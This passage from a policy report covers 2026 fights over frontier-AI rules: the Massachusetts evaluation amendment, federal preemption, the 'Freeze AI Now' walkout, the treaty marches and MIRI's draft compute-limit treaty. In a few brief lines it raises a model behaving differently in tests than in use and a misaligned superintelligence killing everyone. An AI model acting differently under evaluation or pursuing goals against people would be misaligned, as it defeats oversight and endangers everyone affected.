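| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Publish a framework | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
| Massachusetts (Senate bill, not enacted) | January 1, 2027 at the earliest for outside checks | Publish a framework and regular risk reports; report incidents within 15 days | Yearly compliance audit; risk evaluation at least every 120 days |

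New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. Illinois kept its audits despite opposition from several technology trade groups, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that bill.

The two companies disagreed over Massachusetts. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit was like an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like dismantling the engine and putting it back together. OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the dangers that worry lawmakers. The amendment does not make companies wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would have to come from preparing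 for one. That work could still be considerable for a company facing at least three evaluations a year.

The trade groups in Illinois had argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. This problem is more serious for the Massachusetts bill, because companies might have to hire evaluators before the state had decided who was qualified. Evaluations could become compulsory as early as January 1, 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the law took effect to produce a plan that includes standards for evaluators. However, METR and a few other organisations already do this kind of work.

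In testimony on Massachusetts AI bills, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that tests of AI systems become obsolete almost immediately. That would be a strong objection to a law that prescribed particular tests, but Amendment 471 lets evaluators choose their method and requires them to explain it, so they could change their tests as the models changed.

### What could still pass in November

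Massachusetts legislators work in two-year sessions and used to hold their last formal sittings, the ones with recorded votes, by July 31 of the second year. New rules have loosened that deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). According to Senate President Karen Spilka's *Fact Sheet*, both chambers can now meet formally after July to vote on three kinds of business: new spending bills, the governor's vetoes and amendments, and agreements reached by conference committees set up by July 31. A conference committee has three members from each chamber, who try to merge two versions of a bill into one.

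The economic development bill qualified one day before the deadline. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026) gives its history. On July 8 the House voted 148 to 2 for a version with no rules on frontier AI. The Senate replaced the entire text with its own on July 24. The House rejected the Senate's version on July 30, and both chambers appointed negotiators that day. The negotiators are Senators Finegold, Rodrigues and Durant and Representatives Michlewitz, Fiola and Soter.

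When activists rallied outside on November 14, the frontier AI rules could therefore still become law. The six negotiators would first have to agree on a text that kept the rules, and then both chambers and the governor would have to approve it. Activists who cared about this bill had unusually few people to persuade at first. AI bills that had not reached a conference committee by the end of July were harder to enact, because they could pass only in informal sessions, where a single member can block a bill by objecting. Uyterhoeven's bill, filed on August 4, was one of these.

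Negotiators reached no agreement that month. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the week of November 23, according to Katzen (2026), in *Beacon Hill Roll Call*. The talks were still going on December 3. Michlewitz said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while Rodrigues was optimistic, according to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and any unfinished bills expire then.

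The bill may not have been delayed because of AI. It also deals with housing and changes a tax rebate law that voters had approved directly, and the tax change was controversial even in the Senate. The AI rules could fail because the negotiators cannot agree about tax, or they could become law because the House wants the housing provisions enough to accept the AI rules too.

### The fight over preemption

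Even if Massachusetts enacts the rules, Congress could override them. Moore counted four attempts between summer 2025 and June 2026 by Congress and President Trump to restrict state AI laws.

Congressional Republicans first tried to block state AI regulation in summer 2025, when they put a ten-year ban on it into the "One Big Beautiful Bill", a budget package. The US Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after an effort that Moore credits to Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts. Supporters then tried to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, but failed.

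In December 2025, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order that told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told federal agencies to identify "burdensome" state rules and withhold funding, such as money for rural broadband, from states that would not drop them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. Court challenges to it were pending in June 2026.

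In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Trahan says the draft changes state power without removing it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*. Federal law would govern how companies develop models, while states would keep control over how people use them, including cases of discrimination, deception and consumer harm.

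The case for a single national rule is clearest for frontier models, because a company trains one model and offers it in every state. Fifty sets of reporting deadlines and audit rules would add costs without necessarily making the model safer. OpenAI (2025) made this argument in a letter to California's governor, warning of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 state bills. Fowler repeated it about Massachusetts a year later, saying that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". The Massachusetts bill partly addresses this problem by letting companies meet its incident-reporting rules through a federal standard, provided the standard is at least roughly as strict and the attorney general has approved it. The bill makes no similar allowance for the evaluations.

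On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the draft. Moore led the effort with Louis Blessing, a Republican state senator from Ohio, and the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent. They objected mainly that Congress would remove state laws without first creating comprehensive federal protections. They compared this with social media, where in their view letting the industry write its own rules had left families vulnerable.

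The legislators also doubted that courts could separate development from use as neatly as Trahan suggested. For example, if a state banned the use of a hiring program that discriminates against women, the developer could argue that the ban really regulates development, because the fault may lie in the training data. They predicted that technology companies would "weaponize" the provision against laws it was never meant to cover. Bills on training models with copyrighted works would be even more exposed to this argument, as would the Senate's frontier rules, almost all of which apply to developers.

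A group of Massachusetts organisations, including Common Cause and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, also sent Trahan a letter on June 17. They argued that regulators were already falling behind and that a three-year pause on state action would be dangerous. Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House in November, they would probably start from their own framework and concede less to the industry on preemption. The draft did not become law in the following months, and in early October Moberg reported that there was still no formal federal framework for AI safeguards.

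### Moore, Finegold and Healey

Moore and Finegold are both Democrats who want Massachusetts to regulate AI, but they emphasise different dangers. Moore talks mostly about dangers that are "here and now", such as lost jobs, harmful images and discrimination, and regards preemption without federal protections as a giveaway to technology billionaires. Finegold sponsored the rules on catastrophic risk and is less committed to state regulation. In September he said that states should not be pursuing AI legislation at all, but that Massachusetts would continue "until there's a federal law in place". He also presents the rules as compatible with growth, which fits a bill under which the state would borrow $75 million to promote AI.

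Governor Maura Healey has been less specific. She filed the original economic development bill without the AI safeguards while her office was trying to attract AI companies to the state. In September, NewBostonPost reported that she had called for federal regulation. That does not commit her either way on the Senate's rules, since Finegold also wants a federal law and OpenAI argues against the rules on the grounds that regulation should be federal. Her ChatGPT rollout also made Massachusetts a customer of OpenAI, the most prominent opponent of the evaluations. The rollout is not evidence of how she would act on the bill, because the state could keep using ChatGPT if it became law.

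## The student walkout and State House rally of October 20, 2026

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, dozens of people stood on the State House steps and called for a freeze on frontier AI. The rally was the Boston part of a nationwide student walkout whose organisers wanted federal action. Legislators were still negotiating over the Senate's rules for AI developers, but those rules would not stop anyone from training a stronger model, and state officials could not order a national freeze. The local news report, however, led with a speech about AI in schools, where state and local officials have a great deal of power.

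### Who called the walkout

The nonprofit Irreplaceable organised the walkout nationally. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had launched it that August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). They wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation.

The sign-up page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, listed 18 partner organisations at first and 22 later. They included National Nurses United, a trade union; the Sunrise Movement, which organises young people on climate; the consumer group Public Citizen; and Stop the AI Race, which had led the July march in San Francisco. Most of the partners work mainly on other causes. In the earlier marches, people worried about extinction had often started the campaign and then looked for allies, but activists from other causes had founded the lead organisation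 of this one, and extinction campaigners were a minority of its partners.

The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston event. Some recruiting happened at MIT, where a workshop on October 13 invited people to help organise the walkout. Its sign-up form, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), advertised a discussion of labour, democracy and inequality and did not mention extinction.

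The number of campuses that took part is unclear. Two days beforehand, organisers told Boston 25 News that they expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts. A later version of Irreplaceable's sign-up page listed five sites in Massachusetts, more than in any other state, but not Harvard or Tufts. On the day, organisers claimed ten campuses in Boston, according to the State House News Service report in the Athol Daily News. They were probably using "Boston" loosely, since MIT is in Cambridge and Wellesley is in the suburbs.

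The number of campuses involved does not measure how many students walked out. If fewer than a hundred people gathered at the State House and they came evenly from ten campuses, each campus sent fewer than ten. The number of students who left a class could be higher than the size of the crowd, because some may have protested at their own universities, or lower, because the organisers also invited professors, workers and other residents.

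### What they wanted frozen, by whom and until when

The slogan, "Freeze AI Now", was vague, and reporters described the demand in slightly different ways. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that the protesters wanted government to freeze frontier AI. Boston 25 News described a national freeze on AI development, with more public participation in decisions about the technology. The second description is broader and, taken literally, would cover a bank's new fraud detector as well as OpenAI's next model.

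The invitation to the MIT workshop was clearer about how long the freeze should last: until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". This makes the freeze temporary, but leaves open who would write the plan and who would judge whether it was good enough. The freeze could last anywhere from a few weeks to years, depending on how thorough a plan Congress tried to pass.

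The third condition is the most unusual because, under the wording in *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, a company that proved to everyone's satisfaction that its next model was safe would still have to wait until the country had settled how to share the gains. A freeze is valuable in itself to someone who fears extinction, because it keeps a dangerous system from being built, while a nurse or a graduate student worried about work would find it more useful as leverage, since the companies could not continue until other people had got something in return.

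About two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco the same day, and speakers included Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race. According to KQED, the protesters wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set limits on how companies develop and use AI. In March, marchers in the same city had asked the chief executives to commit to a pause themselves. A law would not depend on every competitor volunteering, though it would need a majority in Congress.

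The walkout page quoted Senator Bernie Sanders and linked to the announcement of a bill that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It also quoted people in the industry, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Irreplaceable concluded that "the people building AI say it could kill us all" and are racing ahead anyway.

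These quotations are good evidence that some insiders fear extinction, but weaker evidence that they support a freeze. The page quotes Amodei calling for slower progress, but in the same essay he also rejected a halt to model training. A reader who saw only the quotation could easily think he supported the walkout's demand.

### "Now" and 2029

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets out a much slower timetable than the group's slogan suggests. The group would build a base of supporters in 2026, agree on a shared federal agenda with other organisations in 2027 and press candidates during the 2028 election. A new president and Congress would then pass legislation in the first hundred days of 2029, and binding rules would be in place by January 1, 2030.

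A campaigner who accepts Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months should find that schedule alarming. It better suits someone angry about electricity bills or layoffs. In the group's defence, Trump opposed much milder measures than a freeze, so planning for the next president may be realistic. Demanding a freeze now also does not prevent anyone from accepting one later.

The group's permanent aims are also softer than the October slogan. Irreplaceable sums them up as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The first would give the public control over where companies use AI, the second concerns the economy, and the third would prevent the development of systems that pose existential risks. These aims fairly closely match the oversight, shared benefits and safety in the MIT invitation. They also help explain how so many different organisations could sign up, since each could find its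 own concern among them.

The organisers modelled the walkout on the nuclear freeze movement. On June 12, 1982, a million people filled Central Park in New York, and afterwards, according to the walkout page, "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The two governments agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much the marchers contributed. The campaigners of 1982 wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, whereas a national freeze on AI would bind developers in the United States and leave Chinese ones free to continue. The treaty that marchers requested in November was closer to the 1982 demand than the October walkout's demand was.

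Turnout was far below that of 1982. Organisers counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states. At the State University of New York's Purchase campus, dozens of students from different subjects took part, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If Boston, Purchase and San Francisco were typical, perhaps one or two thousand people took part in total. Even so, 31 states was a wide reach for a group under three months old.

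### The teachers' union on the steps

The Boston rally was scheduled for 1 to 3 p.m. Organisers had promised speakers on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. The news report began with Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association (MTA), speaking with students on either side of him.

Bach asked education workers to use their solidarity to defend their dignity, academic freedom and the teaching methods they know work. Bach said "guidelines and guardrails" were not enough and called "AI literacy" "code for more ed tech subservience". Supporters of AI literacy usually use the term to mean lessons in how AI works and how to use it sensibly. Bach demanded "educators, not ed tech. Schools, not screens. Authentic, not artificial." In the lines quoted by the Athol Daily News, Bach did not ask for a freeze on frontier models.

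The union was already fighting AI in schools. In Springfield, educators had organised against Alpha Schools, a private school chain built around AI tutoring, when it tried to run a pilot programme in a public middle school. McLennan (2026), in *Educators, Parents Oppose an AI Intrusion into Public Schools*, describes a wider complaint that companies bring in AI products and leave teachers and families to opt out, instead of asking them to opt in.

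The Massachusetts Teachers Association (MTA), a union with 117,000 members, set out its position more fully in November in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026), a toolkit for local campaigns. The MTA wants public schools and colleges to avoid AI until people fully understand what harm it could do. It worries that pupils will think less for themselves, that companies will collect their data, and that teachers will lose jobs and professional judgement. The toolkit contains a model resolution for school committees that would impose a moratorium on AI for students, and contract language for union branches to propose in bargaining.

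Like the freeze, this is a halt until some condition is met, but school committees and employers can grant it. Its condition is even harder to meet, because schools have had television for decades and nobody fully understands its effects on children. The vagueness matters less here, because a school committee that changed its mind could lift its moratorium at the next meeting.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association's objection to AI literacy is harder to defend. Pupils will use chatbots at home whatever their school decides, and a lesson on how often chatbots make things up would do little to help the companies that sell them. The union has a stronger case when a vendor provides the lesson or when every pupil has to open an account.

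The demand about schools was also much closer to being met than a freeze on frontier development, which no government had imposed. At the beginning of September, New York City's schools had banned students through eighth grade from using generative AI, News 12 reported.

### Which concerns a freeze would meet

A freeze addresses the fear of extinction more directly than the other worries people brought to the walkout, because that fear is about models nobody has built yet. It would do nothing about a tutoring program that a school has already bought. Bach and the students standing alongside could support each other, but a victory for either would have done almost nothing to solve the other's problem.

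The environmental demand falls between the two. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Companies use data centres both to train new models and to run existing ones, so a freeze would remove only one of the reasons to build more. If use of today's chatbots kept growing, so would the demand for electricity and water.

A freeze would give workers some protection if the danger to their jobs came from future models. It would help those already losing work to current models only if the plan for "shared benefits" included them. Whether it helped people worried about surveillance or democracy would likewise depend on what public oversight the plan provided for.

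Six weeks later, on December 1, the president of another teachers' union, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, proposed restrictions on frontier AI itself. *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. The pause would last until enforceable safeguards, verified by independent experts, were in place. The proposal would also prohibit recursive self-improvement.

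Weingarten's condition is easier to test than the one in the MIT invitation because it does not depend on agreement about the economy, but somebody must still decide which systems are dangerous enough to pause. Weingarten also wrote that AI could "strengthen education to reach more students", a hope absent from Bach's speech. Bach wanted AI out of the classroom, while Weingarten could imagine it there but wanted the most dangerous research to stop.

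### Responses in Boston

The fears behind the walkout had already reached Boston's technology industry. In early October, for CBS News' *Should people be afraid of AI?* (2026), a local television reporter asked industry leaders in the city about predictions by former AI engineers that the technology would end humanity. People with money or careers in AI have a reason to play down such dangers, but the engineers making the predictions had also built careers in the field, and Jacob Coxon had just left his.

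In Boston in September, Anthropic's Brian Peters had called for the government to have the power to step in, but even that falls well short of the freeze the walkout demanded. His proposal would let development continue until somebody found a problem, whereas a freeze would put the burden of proof on developers and make them wait until the public was satisfied.

Students and professors planning the walkout spoke to the public broadcaster GBH the day before it. The title of the resulting report, *‘It’s a black box’* (Adame, 2026), refers to a common argument for putting the burden on developers. A black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot see or explain. If even its developers do not know why a model behaves as it does, its good behaviour in the past is a poor guarantee for the future. Tests could still justify relying on a model, as trials justify prescribing some drugs without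 knowing exactly how they work, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

No Massachusetts legislator or university is known to have responded to the walkout. NewBostonPost and Moberg reported that Governor Healey and Senator Finegold had called for federal regulation, but those calls came before the rally.

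## The State House rally and the marches of November and December 2026

On Saturday, November 14, twenty-five days after the student walkout, activists gathered at the State House again. Jason Fantl went with Logan Riggs and some other friends. Fantl and Riggs thought the event was good except for the chanting. Fantl later wrote a memo on chants and sent it to "AI rally organizers", but did not say whether these included the organizers of the Boston rally.

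Nobody seems to have published a programme, a list of speakers or an estimate of the crowd. It is also unclear who called the rally, what the signs said and whether the participants marched anywhere. Few legislators or staff would have been at work on a Saturday, so the six negotiators who were deciding what to do with the Senate's AI rules probably did not see it.

Local news outlets do not seem to have covered the rally either, but this is only weak evidence that it was tiny. The Daily Hampshire Gazette covered the October rally, which drew just dozens of people, but reporters had other reasons to attend that one, since it was part of a national walkout and the president of the state's largest teachers' union spoke. Reporters could have missed a November crowd of one or two hundred with no well-known speaker, but they could hardly have missed many thousands. When organisers expected more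 than 100,000 people at a "No Kings" rally against the Trump administration in March, GBH News (2026) had a reporter on Boston Common, across the street from the State House.

### Whether Boston belonged to the treaty march

The main evidence that the Boston rally was part of the March for an AI Treaty is that the two events shared a date and that Fantl and Riggs linked to the march's website. They would have had little reason to include the link if the events were unrelated.

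However, organisers elsewhere did not mention Boston in advance. *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, the Paris organisers' notice in the activist events calendar L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, listed marches planned for the same day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Other notices added Toronto and Montreal.

The Paris organisers' list was evidently incomplete, since it left out both Canadian cities, and that could also be why Boston is missing. Local activists may have joined late or planned their own rally for the same date. The omission suggests that the main organisers did little to promote the Boston rally, which would fit a modest local gathering.

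The location does not establish whether the rally was about state law or a treaty. The State House is where people in Boston go to protest, and the October protesters had stood on the same steps to demand a national freeze, which state officials could not grant.

### Five days before the summit

President Trump was due to meet President Xi on Thursday, November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Paris organisers said they were marching on the Saturday before because of that meeting. A meeting between the two leaders is an obvious opportunity for campaigners who want both governments to stop together. PauseAI had similarly protested ahead of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

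The two presidents had already met at the White House on September 24. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that AI posed a risk to both countries, but that competition made it hard for them to cooperate. Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, had also protested a week before that meeting. It addressed that protest to San Francisco's city government, but by November it was appealing to the two presidents.

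The march took place five days before the summit, too late to influence most of the preparation, because officials usually negotiate the substance of such meetings well in advance. Publicity was a more realistic goal, since reporters covering the summit had a reason to mention the marchers' appeal. At least one outlet, a Greek news site, put the appeal to Trump and Xi in its headline the next morning.

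### San Francisco and Paris

That report, Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), drew on a correspondent from the French news agency AFP and put the San Francisco crowd at about 150. The protesters outside OpenAI's headquarters chanted that they did not want an AI race or a war of robots, and one carried a sign calling AI a weapon of mass destruction. Trazzi told them that American and Chinese companies might soon build an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone present.

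Protesters called for a treaty outside OpenAI's front door, although OpenAI cannot sign one. A former software engineer in the crowd said that if only Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI would take the lead, and if only the United States slowed down, China would. For the same reason, Trazzi's group had asked each company for a promise that would apply only if its competitors made it too. A treaty would apply the same condition to countries.

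The argument assumes that Chinese developers are close enough behind to take the lead. Amodei had pointed out that a larger American lead would allow a temporary slowdown even if China did not take part, but the marchers were asking for a stop.

The Paris organisers chose a route that matched their demand more closely. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026), a preview for the technology site Clubic, called the route highly symbolic in its headline. Marchers were to gather near the American embassy at eleven in the morning, walk along the Seine, stop near the Chinese embassy at noon and finish by one o'clock at the Trocadéro, where, the organisers pointed out, the United Nations had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By stopping near both embassies, they avoided a weakness of the October walkout, whose demand for a national freeze would have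 bound only American developers.

Stop the AI Race, the French group Pause IA and the unnamed hosts who posted the notice jointly organized the Paris march. They urged readers to register and bring others, saying a large turnout was "très important". It is unclear how many people came or whether the march kept to its timetable.

### One treaty or a longer list

The marchers' requests differed by city. According to Skai.gr, the San Francisco protesters wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The Paris organisers asked for an agreement to stop the AI arms race.

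Ending an AI arms race and banning superintelligence could lead to different treaties. Two governments could end the race by agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI, and both could still reach superintelligence slowly. They could also ban superintelligence but keep competing to build better military drones, which many people would still call an arms race. The difference matters little to someone deciding whether to march, but negotiators would have to settle it at the start.

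Stop AI, the group known for barricading OpenAI's offices, circulated a longer list of demands that included ending the data centre buildout and military AI. The additions could attract people who had little interest in superintelligence, such as residents fighting a data centre or people who had protested in March against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

But the longer list is much harder for a president to accept. A ban on superintelligence would leave companies' present products alone, whereas ending the buildout would mean abandoning construction that investors have already paid for, and ending military AI would take away systems that armed forces already use. The campaign against data centres does not need Trump or Xi, because local officials can often refuse permission for a site. A protester who supported all of Stop AI's demands might do better to take some of them to a planning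 board. No speeches or leaflets from the Boston rally have been found, so it is impossible to tell whether people there heard the short demand, the long list or something about Massachusetts law.

### London, November 21

A week later, on November 21, PauseAI marched in London. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, described hundreds of people gathering outside the BBC and walking to the entrance of Downing Street. One placard called AI the stupidest way to die, another seems to have adapted the London Underground's "mind the gap" warning to AI safety, and a third said it was not too late to regulate.

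PauseAI aimed its February march mainly at the companies, but a campaigner quoted by PauseAI (2026) was already complaining that ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority yet had produced no new law, "not even a consultation". In November the group took that complaint to Downing Street.

The two accounts of the November march differ on what the protesters wanted. Anadolu Ajansı reported that speakers urged the government to prepare stricter regulation. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article on the small website Auton AI News, describes a demand for a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. PauseAI may have asked for both, or Anadolu's reporter may have used "regulation" to mean any government restriction. Fantl and Riggs may have used the word just as loosely about Boston, so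 what they called an "AI regulation rally" could have been a rally for a treaty.

Regulation already had some support in Parliament. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, had called for an AI law and an independent regulator to deal with risks to human rights. Such a law could leave companies free to train stronger models.

Britain could do more about frontier AI than Massachusetts could, because Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, has its headquarters in London. A British moratorium would directly affect DeepMind but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's work in California, and Google could move some of its research abroad. PauseAI had acknowledged this problem when it advertised the February march, arguing that everyone needed to slow down together instead of letting one company or country race ahead.

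### London, December 5

Two weeks after PauseAI's march, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led another from the BBC to Downing Street, called the "March Against the Machines". PauseAI and Pull the Plug had used the same name for their joint march in February, so the attendance figures for the two are easy to confuse.

According to Mills, hundreds of people followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The protesters wanted immediate state controls on the expansion of AI and data centres, and campaigners drew attention to the energy that large models use. The participants included Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

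In February, people worried about extinction and people worried about existing harms marched together. That winter their organisations held separate marches two weeks apart, apparently along much the same route. There is no sign that they had quarrelled, and some people may have joined both marches. Extinction Rebellion was a natural partner for Pull the Plug, since one of Extinction Rebellion's co-founders had helped to set up the newer group. Separate events also let each side make its own demand, so the December marchers could ask for limits on data centres without having to explain how these would prevent extinction.

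### How many people marched

Estimates of PauseAI's November march range from "hundreds" to about 1,000. These may be consistent, since a reporter could describe a crowd of 900 either way. Mills gives the higher figure alongside PauseAI's description of the march as its largest yet, so the figure probably came from the organisers, who have an interest in a high count. Their record is fairly good, though, since PauseAI's February count was close to the estimate by Transformer's reporter.

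The table lists the November and December marches alongside earlier ones in the same two cities. All took place on a Saturday except the Dreamforce protest on Thursday, September 17.

| Date in 2026 | City | Organisers | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | 300 to 500 | Transformer; PauseAI; Pull the Plug |
| March 21 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | A speaker at the march |
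| July 11 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and partners | Hundreds | Hunter |
| September 17 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| November 14 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | Skai.gr |
| November 21 | London | PauseAI | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills |
| December 5 | London | Extinction Rebellion, Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Mills |

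San Francisco's crowd in November was about the same size as in March and probably smaller than in July. Between March and November, the public had learned about the Hugging Face break-in, and the heads of the leading companies had called for slower progress. Neither noticeably increased turnout at Trazzi's marches. The July march had the support of a broad coalition, which may have affected turnout more than the news did. The November marches were also spread over several cities, so some people who might have travelled to San Francisco could protest closer to home.

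The London turnout looks more encouraging for the campaigners. If the figure of 1,000 is right, PauseAI roughly tripled its February turnout, and did so without Pull the Plug as a co-organiser. That would make it less likely that the February march was large mainly because it combined two causes. If the true number was nearer 400, turnout hardly grew.

San Francisco is the only city with a published estimate of turnout on November 14. If Boston and the other five cities had each drawn as many people, about a thousand would have marched that day. This is a rough guess, and probably too high for Boston, because Stop the AI Race has held most of its protests in San Francisco. A thousand is about one per cent of the number of pledges MIRI wants before it sets a date for its march in Washington, and about one per cent of the turnout organisers expected at the No Kings rally in Boston alone.

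The October walkout had reached many more places, probably because its partners included national organisations that already had members across the country. The treaty march depended more on groups founded specifically to oppose AI development, and these had few members outside a handful of large cities.

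## The treaty the marchers asked for and the arguments about it

The marchers appealed to two presidents because they expected neither country to stop on its own. Scher and colleagues describe those racing towards superintelligence as stuck in a collective action problem, the same prisoner's dilemma that AI company employees had described in their July letter.

### Why neither country stops alone

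In the simplest version of the problem, the United States and China can each stop or race. The table shows how each country ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number before the Chinese one.

| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China stops (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2, although each would get 3 if they both stopped. The same reasoning applies to two companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

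A treaty is meant to change these rankings. If inspectors could catch a country that raced alone, and other countries would punish it, racing alone might become less attractive than a joint halt.

The rankings hold only if each government believes that superintelligence would benefit whoever had it alone, but that a race would leave that government worse off than a joint halt. A president who considers fears of extinction overblown might prefer the race and so have no reason to want a treaty.

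The rival also has to be close behind. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Considering only two players is a simplification, since they also warned that a deal between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years.

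Scher questions whether racing alone deserves a 4. He points out that nuclear weapons gave their owners an advantage over their opponents, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else.

Suppose the American government came to believe this so firmly that it preferred to stop racing no matter what China did. If China still ranked the outcomes as in the table, it would race, because it prefers 4 to 3. It would have little reason to sign a treaty, since it would already have its favourite outcome. The United States could not credibly threaten to start racing again, so it would have to offer China something or make racing less attractive, for example by restricting China's supply of chips.

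If each government preferred to stop whatever the other did, they would hardly need a treaty. In a middle case, each would prefer to stop if the other did but would rather race than be left behind. A joint halt would then hold as long as each trusted the other to comply, so the treaty would need good inspectors more than harsh punishments. Persuading governments that superintelligence is dangerous to its owner could therefore make a treaty much easier to keep, but only if both believed it.

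### How the treaty would work

MIRI, the nonprofit planning the 100,000-person march in Washington, has drafted such a treaty. The draft that Scher presented in August 2025 had 16 articles and created an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper that followed in November proposes an executive council that would begin with the United States and China and could later admit other powerful states. The two countries would try to persuade nearly every other government to join by offering security and access to computing power, and could impose sanctions where these offers were not enough.

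The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the 10^24 limit in about 28 hours. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its owners could keep running it but could not legally train another model on that scale.

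Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Scher compares further development to driving towards a cliff in fog.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to find the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, uses about as much as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the key component of new chips, and inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

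Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect people who own gaming computers. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations but a week to reach 10^22. The rule would therefore do much more to prevent banned training runs than to catch unapproved medium-sized ones.

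Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. In large training runs, groups of chips constantly exchange updates, while groups used for inference hardly need to communicate. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups, which would make training inefficient but barely affect inference. They could also ask for a record of a job, repeat a small part of it on other chips and check that the results matched. Ideally the chips would report what they were doing, but Scher thinks current chips are not secure enough against a government that owns them and wants to tamper with them. Inspectors would therefore need ongoing physical access at first.

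The treaty would also restrict research, because companies can make models more capable by improving their methods without using more chips. It would ban work that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing specific applications such as self-driving cars. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers.

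Scher calls the research ban "only a little crazy" and cites the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some ideas about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone has them. He concedes that American courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. An AI research ban would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the others would begin with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. They could then sabotage or, as a last resort, destroy its AI infrastructure. Scher's precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the American and Israeli air strikes on it in 2025. Such attacks are the most alarming part of the plan, because a country with nuclear weapons might retaliate. Sanctions would be safer, but might not work quickly enough if the country's AI project were close to success.

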